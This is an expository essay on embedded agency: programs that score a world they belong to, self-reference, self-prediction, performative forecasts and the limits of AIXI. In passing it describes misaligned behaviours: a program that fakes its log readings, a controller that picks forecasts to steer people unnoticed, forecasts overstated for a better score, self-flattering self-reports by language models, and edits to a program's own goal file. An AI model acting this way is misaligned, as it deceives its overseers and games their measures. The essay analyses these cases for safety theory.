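# Self-reference in programs that optimize a world they are part of

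## What changes when the program is part of the world it scores?

A program that pursues a goal needs a way to rank outcomes. In decision theory and much of the theory of artificial intelligence, this is a utility function, a formal rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. If the outcomes are whole histories of the world and the program runs in that world, the rule scores the program too. The heat from its processor, the changes people make to its code and the later versions that replace it are all events in the history, and any of them can raise or lower the score. To choose actions that lead to a high score, the program has to reason about itself. Researchers study the resulting problems under the name "embedded agency", where an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and an embedded agent is part of the world it acts on.

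Most of the mathematics of rational choice treats the chooser as separate from the world. A small example shows what this assumption leaves out.

### A greenhouse and its controller

A program called the controller must keep a greenhouse between 18 and 22 °C for as many of the next 100 hours as possible. It can switch a heater on and off and open a roof vent. The computer that runs it is inside the greenhouse and warms the air, especially under heavy load. The state of this world consists of the air temperature, a log of thermometer readings, the controller's code, and a goal file that holds the target range. The controller can change the temperature through the heater, the vent and the computer's waste heat, and it can change the other three because they are files on its disk.

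A goal definition is a utility function that gives every possible history of the world a score. For the greenhouse, a history is the full record of the state from hour 1 to hour 100, and its score is the number of hours in which the air is between 18 and 22 °C. Scores therefore range from 0 to 100.

The rule depends on the temperature of the air and not on the log. Many formal treatments instead define utility on the agent's own record of actions and observations, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) do in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In the greenhouse, those observations are the log. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes how an agent that earns reward for smiling faces on its video input can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes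 that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the modelled state. The controller would then score its best estimate of the air temperature, using the log as evidence.

The controller cannot predict which history will follow, because the weather is uncertain. Expected utility accounts for this by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If some way of running the greenhouse would give 90 good hours in mild weather and 60 in a hot spell, and the chance of mild weather is 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest expected score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) adds that, strictly speaking, an outcome must describe the entire world in which the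 decision-maker ends up, though authors often omit facts that the decision will not alter. If a controller can rewrite its own code, the description of each outcome must include that code, because the controller's decisions may alter it.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history of observations. For the greenhouse, one complete policy is to open the vent if the last reading was above 21 °C, switch on the heater if it was below 19 °C, and otherwise leave both off. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy slightly more generally, as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy can also choose actions at random.

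Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes a policy, which is an abstract function, from a program, which is code that has to compute that function on a particular machine in the time available. In chess under tournament rules, for example, a function that always picks the best move exists, but no program on a personal computer can compute those moves in time. The difference is even greater in the greenhouse, because computing has side effects there. One program could apply the vent-and-heater rule after a fraction of a second's work, while another could overheat the tomatoes by doing an hour of pointless arithmetic before applying the same rule.

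A world model is the program's representation of how the world works and what state it is in. Zhu stresses that it need not capture every aspect of the environment. The controller's model might include the air temperature, the weather forecast and the rate at which the glass loses heat, but nothing about the plants. Designers don't have to build a world model on purpose. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The model may still leave out the computer the program runs on. In that case the controller will repeatedly predict too low a temperature for the greenhouse, especially after the hours in which it computed most, because it doesn't account for the computer's heat.

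### The player and the robot

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the gamepad, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function on which to try out inputs. Her decision is one more fact about her environment, and only one of the actions she considers will ever happen.

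Alexei is a dualistic agent, meaning that he stands outside his environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. The best-known formal example is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. According to Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, still treats an agent's policy as separate from its world.

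Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent, and the controller has all of them. First, it lacks well-defined input and output channels. The controller affects the greenhouse through its waste heat as well as the vent, and the greenhouse can affect the controller through condensation dripping onto the disk as well as through the thermometer.

A program that is part of the world it scores is smaller than that world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by representing an agent as an automaton that runs inside a larger computation. Similarly, a patch of cells can run a machine inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all change by one local rule. Such an agent always has less capacity than its environment.

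The other two marks are that an embedded agent can reason about itself and improve itself, and that it consists of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. The controller can read and edit its own code, and its memory is hardware that can overheat like anything else in the room. The four marks are connected. The controller can improve itself only because it has parts to change, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which would make the channels even less clearly defined.

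Soares's Heating Up game illustrates what the dualistic picture leaves out. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one prize, or crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Whether the agent should crack the box depends on its hardware and how it does the calculation. An environment that receives only the agent's actions cannot represent this game, because two agents can send the same action after producing different amounts of heat.

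### Scoring a program from outside

The goal of an embedded program is well defined. Suppose the greenhouse's designers sit at a desk far away and have three programs to choose from. The thermostat follows the vent-and-heater rule. The planner simulates the coming weather in detail every hour before it acts, so its decisions are better but its processor runs hot. The log-writer enters 20 °C in the log every hour and leaves the heater and the vent alone. The designers put the chance of mild weather at 0.8 and the chance of a hot spell at 0.2. The figures in the table are illustrative, but a good enough simulator would supply real ones.

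| Program | Good hours in mild weather | Good hours in a hot spell | Expected score | Expected good hours according to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 90 | 60 | 84 | 84 |
| Planner | 95 | 30 | 82 | 82 |
| Log-writer | 40 | 10 | 34 | 100 |

The thermostat scores highest. The planner does better in mild weather, but in a hot spell the heat from its own computing pushes the air above 22 °C, which lowers its score without the goal definition needing a special clause about computers. The log-writer scores lowest, although it would have scored highest if the goal definition had counted log entries.

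The reasoning behind the table is general. Write w for one complete way the world might be apart from the program: the weather, the cracks in the glass, everything. Write P(w) for its probability. The designers install program p at hour 0, and from then on the laws of the world take over. They fix the temperature and they also run the program, and the result is one history, h(p, w). The goal definition u gives that history a score. The expected score of the program is then a sum over all w:

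V(p) = Σ P(w) · u(h(p, w))

In the greenhouse, u lies between 0 and 100, so V(p) does too. A disk of n bits can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs, so the set of scores is finite and has a largest member. A best program therefore exists, though several may tie.

Both conditions are needed. Without a bound on the score, the average can be infinite or have no definite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic case, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2ⁿ units if that happens on toss n. The first toss contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the average, the second ¼ × 4 = 1, and so on, so the sum is infinite. In a variant called the Pasadena game, gains and losses alternate, and reordering the terms can make them add up to any number. The list of programs must be finite because an endless list could contain programs that score 99, 99.9,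 99.99 and so on, with no best one.

The argument does not restrict what the programs do. If a program loops forever trying to simulate itself, the hundred hours still pass and the history still gets its score. Russell and Subramanian likewise let the machine output a null action if a program has not reached a decision when its time step ends. If a program rewrites its own code in hour 3, the rest of the history contains whatever the new code does.

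The program may even edit the goal file, but that file is only a copy of the goal definition and is part of the state of the world. The designers still score by the original. Similarly, Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment because it defines the designer's problem. They add that a program need not contain any representation of it. The thermostat, for example, never opens the goal file.

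Bounded optimality means looking for the best program instead of the best action. For example, a chess computer might have 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits. The number of possible programs is then 2 to the power of about 67 million, and at least one of them has the best expected result under tournament conditions. The agent in this account is still outside its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) extends the idea to programs that the environment itself computes and can overwrite. The best such program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so improves its expected result.

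This shows that a best program exists, but there are too many candidates for anyone to find it by trying them all. The sum also needs the probabilities P(w) as an input. Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's version requires someone to supply a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so the formula explains little about how an agent inside the world should learn about it.

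Demski and Garrabrant's deeper objection is that comparing programs by considering each in the greenhouse already requires dividing the world into a slot for the program and everything else. They regard making that division as most of the difficulty. The designers can make it because they are outside the greenhouse, but a program running inside cannot observe how the world depends on its choice in the way they can. This objection seems right. It doesn't affect whether a best program exists, but it means the program can't simply copy the designers' method. Even the designers are outside only in a relative sense, since, as Orseau and Ring remark, programmers are part of the environment too. For the greenhouse, it is enough that the designers' calculations don't affect it during the hundred hours.

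### The same sum from inside

Designers who could evaluate every program in advance would not need one that reasons about its goal. They would install the program that scored highest, and if it were something as simple as a thermostat, self-reference would not arise. But Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with goals that require a system to learn for itself and figure out many things its designers do not know. Such a system has to do at least part of the evaluation itself, while it runs and with the resources it has.

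Suppose the planner tries this in hour 1. It has to describe the world, predict the history, compare its options, consider modifying itself and perhaps delegate the work. Each of these tasks poses a different difficulty.

1. A description of the greenhouse in every detail would have to include, also in every detail, the computer that stores the description, and as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head."
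2. The history depends on what the planner will do, so it must predict its own actions along with the weather, as the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do, while its next action still hangs on the calculation it is in the middle of.
3. To compare opening the vent with keeping it shut the planner needs a score for each, but its code settles which one it does, and if the planner knows this, the other has probability zero and the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero.
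4. An agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators can in principle modify its own code or goal, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so the planner's options include edits to the very files that will rank its options in hour 2.
5. If the planner can delegate to a more capable successor, it must decide whether to trust a program whose actions it cannot work out beforehand, since a planner that could work them all out would have little need of the successor.

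## Can a program know its own code and predict its own output?

To compare its options from inside the greenhouse, the planner has to describe itself and predict what it will do. A program can hold a complete copy of its own source code. It cannot, in general, store its complete current state along with a model of everything else, and it cannot always predict its own output before producing it. People often conflate these three claims, but they are compatible because source code, current state and future output are different things.

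### Programs that contain their own source code

It may seem that a program can't contain its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, avoids the regress by using one piece of text twice. The trick also works in English:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

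Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole program, and `%r` marks a gap in it. The command `c % c` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The result is the original line. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares quines to the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed in the late 1940s. One part of that machine builds a new machine by following a blueprint, and another part copies the blueprint without interpreting it.

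Kleene's recursion theorem extends the trick from printing to any computation. For any procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). For example, if f(x) is a program that prints the number of characters in x, then e prints its own length. In effect, a programmer can write "let s be my own source code" in any program and then use s in the rest of the computation.

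The proof defines, for any program text u, a program d(u) that runs u on the text u and then runs the output as a program. Let v be a program that turns any u into f(d(u)), and let e be d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on the text v. The output is f(d(v)), which is f(e), so e then runs f(e).

This gives a program its code as the author wrote it. If condensation flips a bit on the greenhouse computer's disk, a quine stored there may print text that no longer matches the code on the disk.

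### Why a complete model of the world does not fit

The planner's world includes both the greenhouse and the planner. The planner's state consists of its code and everything else in its memory, so an exact model of that world would fill the memory with the planner's own state and leave no room for the greenhouse.

If the planner's memory has n bits and the rest of the world has m bits, the whole world has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible states. Under any fixed way of reading the memory, each of its 2ⁿ possible contents describes at most one state of the whole world. So the description can be exactly right in at most 2ⁿ of the 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states, or one in 2ᵐ. With only ten bits outside the planner's memory, that is at most one in 1,024.

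A reader of Demski and Garrabrant objected that many fractals contain exact copies of themselves, so a part can represent a larger whole perfectly. Another reader replied that this works only for infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole, and real computers have finite memory.

A better objection is that the description could be compressed. The template in the quine above has 21 characters and the program has 41, so a description can be shorter than the thing it describes. If every pane in the greenhouse is in the same condition, one entry can describe them all. But the counting argument already covers every possible code, including compressed ones. A code that shortens the descriptions of regular worlds lengthens those of irregular ones, and the planner's world may not be regular. Zhang and colleagues add that a shorter description tends to need a more complicated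 decoder, which the program also has to describe.

The size argument therefore rules out a guarantee of a complete model but leaves plenty of room for a useful one. *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's work published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allows that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. The agent could still work out only some of their consequences, and it might fail to predict its own next action.

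### Programs that contradict their own predictions

Suppose someone claims to have a universal predictor P. It takes the text of any program that ends by either opening the vent or keeping it shut, always finishes, and always names the right action. A contrary program D refutes the claim:

1. D writes out its own source code, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. D runs P on that text and reads the answer.
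3. If the answer is "open", D keeps the vent shut. If the answer is "shut", D opens it.

Because P always finishes, D does too. If P outputs "open", the vent stays shut, and if P outputs "shut", the vent opens. P is wrong about D in both cases, so no universal predictor exists. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case which does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal predictor predicts for it. Alan Turing used the same pattern to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

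D is an ordinary program, and anyone can find out what it does by running it. The problem arises only when D can read P's prediction before acting. For example, P might be the planner's own forecasting routine, and D might be the planner with a last step that does the opposite of what P forecasts.

Most planners have no such step, but similar situations can arise without anyone designing them. MIRI gives the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently from whatever it shows. Rock-paper-scissors creates the same problem if both players try to win and can predict each other better than chance. In game theory, the solution is for each player to choose each move with probability 1/3. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It also randomizes when any fixed answer would turn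 out to be false.

Even a program without a contrary step can't use exact simulation to predict its output before producing it. Suppose the planner finishes its run after t steps, and the run includes a step-by-step simulation of the whole run. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation takes at least t steps, and the planner needs at least one more to act on the result. Then t would have to be at least t + 1, which is impossible. Instead, the simulated planner starts a simulation of its own, which starts another, and none of them finishes. The same regress occurs when two agents try to simulate each other.

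Limiting the number of simulated steps stops the regress. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates its own code for at most T steps. This shows how the program's run begins, but not necessarily how it ends. A shortcut can sometimes predict a program's output without simulating every step. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes about n steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer almost at once. But if the planner had a shortcut to its own decision, it could use the shortcut to decide, and the prediction would no longer come before the decision.

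Neither argument rules out less ambitious self-prediction. The planner may be able to verify from its code that it never runs the heater with the vent open, or that it always keeps the vent shut below 5 °C, without knowing what it will do this afternoon. If it opened the vent on 70 of the last 100 similar afternoons, it can estimate a 0.7 probability of opening it today. Logical inductors give a general theory of such estimates. They assign probabilities to mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit by betting against them.

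Predicting a probability doesn't work for every contrary program, however. Suppose D reads a probability p that it will open the vent, opens it if p is at most ½, and keeps it shut otherwise. The true probability is then 1 when p is at most ½ and 0 when p is higher, so it never equals p. If D instead opens the vent with probability 1 − p, the prediction ½ is correct. A correct prediction exists in this second case because the true probability changes continuously with the prediction.

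### Forecasts that change what they predict

Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one such forecast exists, because f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

Economists worked this out long before anyone applied it to AI. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers many variables at once, to answer the worry that nobody can publish a correct social forecast because people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it, because the forecaster has to know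 f, including how far people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose the greenhouse has a heavy shade that takes two people to unroll. Each morning the controller displays the probability p that both gardeners will come. Neither wants a wasted trip, so each comes with probability p, independently of the other. The true probability that both come is therefore p², and p = p² has two solutions, 0 and 1. Nobody comes if the controller displays 0, and both come if it displays 1. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the controller displays. If its goal definition counts good hours and the shade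 adds ten of them, it will display 1, but it will display 0 if the goal also penalizes labour heavily enough. An observer who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would not notice that the controller was choosing them to influence the gardeners.

Rewarding accuracy can make a forecaster prefer some accurate forecasts to others. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has the highest expected score, provided the report doesn't affect the event. One example is the quadratic score, whose expected value is 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)² when the forecast is p and the true probability is q. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. In the example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning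 each matches the probability of a run that results from publishing it. Their expected quadratic scores are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. The middle forecast scores lower because it is more uncertain, although it is just as honest, while forecasts of a probably safe bank and a probable collapse score the same.

The forecast with the best score may not be self-consistent. Suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, which scores 0.52. A forecast of 1 makes the true probability 0.8 and scores 0.6. The forecaster does better by overstating the probability, because this makes the event easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range. For events with two outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast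 as close to a fixed point as they like, but with three or more outcomes no scoring rule can do this in general.

Their alternative is to hold the true probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, then let the world react and repeat. When this process settles, it settles on an honest forecast, and no step selects for a particular one. The result can still depend heavily on the starting point. If the greenhouse controller starts at 0.9 and keeps replacing p with p², it gets 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and so on down to 0. The gardeners come in only if it starts at exactly 1.

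### How well language models predict themselves

Language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it, can answer questions about their own future behaviour, and researchers can check the answers by running the models. In 2024 Binder and colleagues gave models further training, called fine-tuning, to predict properties of their own answers. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recounts, these models predicted themselves better than other models could when given the same information. That would suggest privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models predict similar models well and each model is most similar to itself.

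*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training each on data about itself and on data about the other. Training improved the predictions, but the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. The paper reports no evidence of privileged access.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test with twelve models, counting three of them twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different conditions. The correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but answers about "capable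 AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviours 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes some evidence on the other side. Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights, such as how much price should matter. The models' reports of these weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. But training may have stored the weights as facts about the model, which it could report without monitoring its choices.

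Fine-tuning a model to predict itself raises the fixed-point problem, because the training can change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. Self-prediction improved on the trained task, but the behaviour also changed, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before training. On a measure of the tendency to agree, Llama-3.3-70B shifted by 0.27 and Gemma-4-31B by only 0.05. Gemma almost reached a fixed point after one round, since the record it learned from still described its behaviour.

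Predicting success is a different task because it depends on the problem as well as the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Half of the tasks were within their ability. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half and made a profit. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates, so they lost money because the estimates were wrong.

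*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks. A separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished code. In the table, discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

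| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the attempt | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help and may have hurt, but with 100 tasks, the differences are too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewers. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that in long tasks, measures of a model's uncertainty separate failures from successes mainly near the end. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) still found that models were overconfident before starting command-line tasks, by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 22 and 38 points for the smaller models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B.

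The diagonal argument does not explain these errors, since nobody built the tasks to contradict the forecasts. Some of the errors are also easy to fix. Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's average gap between confidence and success by rescaling its estimates afterwards. However, rescaling doesn't help identify which tasks will fail, and the models' estimates predicted that poorly.

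### Does complete self-modification require complete self-description?

A program that predicts itself badly may still be able to change itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that this ability has a limit, which they call the introspection threshold. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it contains a description of itself that it can read, simulate and change. Their supporting theorem is about systems that can make any edit to any region of their own source code and keep this ability afterwards. It assumes that the system computes its own edits and that nothing outside the system supplies its code.

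The proof uses an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program must output a successor identical to itself, which means outputting its own complete source. A finite text can't contain a literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so the program must generate its source from a stored description, as a quine does.

The weak point is the assumption that making an edit means outputting the whole program. Suppose the controller raises the upper limit in its goal file from 22 to 23 °C by writing to one address on the disk. It needs only the address and the new value, not the rest of its code. A routine that can write any value to any address can make every other edit the same way, and it makes the empty edit by doing nothing. The theorem's definition is also too strong if read literally, because "any edit" includes replacing the whole program with an instruction to halt, after which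 the program can no longer make edits.

Zhang and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first is a system that gets its code from its environment. Many ordinary programs qualify, including the greenhouse controller, because an operating system usually lets a program read its own file. The second is random change, which they associate with degeneration. But random edits can improve a program if something tests the results and keeps the better versions. The theorem is convincing for sealed programs that must write out each successor in full, but it doesn't establish a threshold for self-improving systems in general.

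Even a complete self-description would not tell a program which edits to make. Zhang and colleagues prove this using Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour meets a given standard, unless all programs meet it or none do. A controller with a perfect copy of its code and the ability to rewrite every line could still have no general method for telling which rewrites would raise its score.

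## What goes wrong when an ideal optimizer believes it stands outside the world?

A program with unlimited computing power would escape many of the limits on predicting itself, but it could still fail to treat itself as part of the world. The standard example is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent. It can learn any computable environment, but its definition excludes environments that run AIXI or interfere with it.

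### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t, AIXI sends an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about the environment, so it considers every program that could be producing the percepts. At step k it takes the action

```
aₖ = argmax  Σ     …  max  Σ     (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W
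     aₖ      oₖrₖ     aₘ   oₘrₘ

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ
```

k is the current step and m is the last step of AIXI's life. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each q is a program that reads actions and prints percepts, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. W is the total weight of the programs that would print exactly these percepts in response to these actions. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. Each Σ sums over the percepts the environment might return, and each max picks the best action in reply. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that the sums and maxima alternate because they follow the order of events, much as in the analysis of a board game.

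Suppose AIXI runs the greenhouse and maximizes only the next reward, and only two programs fit its percepts so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs a reward of 1 if AIXI opens the vent and 0 if AIXI keeps it shut. The other is 12 bits long and does the reverse. Opening the vent scores 2⁻¹⁰ and keeping it shut scores 2⁻¹², a quarter as much, so AIXI opens it. If the reward is 0, the 10-bit program has output the wrong percept and drops out of every later sum.

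This way of learning is powerful. It is based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighing all programs that could have produced it. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number proportional to √E (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, measured as expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

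The formula places AIXI outside its environment in two ways. First, in U(q, a₁…aₘ), the program q receives only AIXI's actions, so it can't respond to the heat of AIXI's processor or alter AIXI's code. Second, because each later max stands for AIXI's own choice, the formula values the future as if a perfectly working AIXI will pick the best action at step k + 1, whatever happens at step k.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

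No program in AIXI's hypothesis class can run AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class. Those environments are lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate their probabilities with estimates that only rise toward the true value. A function is limit computable if a program can print guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if the guesses go up and down and nobody can tell when they have settled. For example, one can guess that a given program runs forever and change the guess if it stops.

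Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and although either will do, the tie is hard to detect. A version that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best is limit computable, given a suitable definition of the value of future rewards. But even this version is too hard for a lower semicomputable environment to compute. AIXI therefore assigns probability zero to any world with a working AIXI inside it, and no evidence can raise that probability.

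Limiting the computation doesn't help. Soares considers a predictor that examines only programs shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. To examine them all, the predictor must run for more than t steps per turn, and so must any world that contains it. So it assigns probability zero to its own existence. Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, has limits of this kind and needs on the order of t · 2ˡ steps per turn, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ when l = 1,000.

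This doesn't by itself make AIXI act badly. People don't know their own brains in detail either, and AIXI only needs to predict how its percepts depend on its actions. Trouble can arise when something in the world changes how AIXI works.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* page). AIXI gives some weight to programs in which dropping the anvil earns a high reward, but no weight to the possibility that the anvil will change the computation that picks its next action.

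However, AIXI can represent something close to death. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop printing, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that AIXI dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

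The agent's behavior then depends on the range of the rewards. Suppose the reward for staying alive in the greenhouse is 0.3 an hour and the reward for death is 0, so a reward maximizer avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here the reward for staying alive falls to −0.7 while the reward for death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment tries to avoid death when rewards run from 0 to 1 and seeks it when they run from −1 to 0.

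They also prove that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, whatever the true risk. Each new percept is evidence against the programs that predicted its death, and AIXI never observes its own death, which would be evidence for them. This confidence applies only to the course of action it takes. AIXI can still assign a high probability of death to actions it has avoided, which could include dropping an anvil.

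Rob Bensinger had argued that AIXI's dualism makes it a poor foundation for AI. In the comments on his post *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), he conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually arrived at one. But he maintained that a program that stops printing represents the end of everything, not a world that carries on without AIXI. The distinction makes no difference for an agent that maximizes its own rewards, because it gets zero reward either way. It would matter a great deal for the greenhouse controller, whose goal definition still counts good hours after its computer has failed.

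A commenter on the same post suggested a way for such an agent to learn about anvils safely. Several AIXItl machines would share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each could read the others' observations and rewards. If someone then dropped an anvil on one machine, the others would receive garbage from it and might infer that anvils would do the same to machines like themselves. Another commenter had objected that the destruction of one machine is just one more input to the next, since its own percepts continue. That is true, but people also learn about death from what happens to others.

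Hutter's reply to the anvil problem is that people believed for much of history in a soul separate from the body, and this dualism did them little harm. But people also feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. Designers can similarly reduce the reward whenever AIXI's hardware is at risk, and AIXI can learn to avoid whatever leads to low rewards without knowing what its hardware is. Until it has learned this, someone has to protect it, and a parent commenting on Bensinger's post remarked that the same is true of children.

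The anvil problem shows that AIXI cannot represent one kind of damage and isn't guaranteed to protect itself, but it doesn't prove that AIXI will destroy itself.

### Overheating and radiation

Soares argues that AIXI's framework can't represent the Heating Up game, in which the heat from cracking a box of prizes can destroy them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn what accompanies them, including heat. After losing the prizes a few times, it could learn that trying to crack the box gives a reward of 0. If it can't control its computations, the game is unfair to it, though with experience it could still predict that it will overheat.

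Wyeth is right about what an approximation could learn, but Soares was also making a point about measurement. A score based only on an agent's actions can't account for the heat the agent gave off in choosing them, however well the agent learns.

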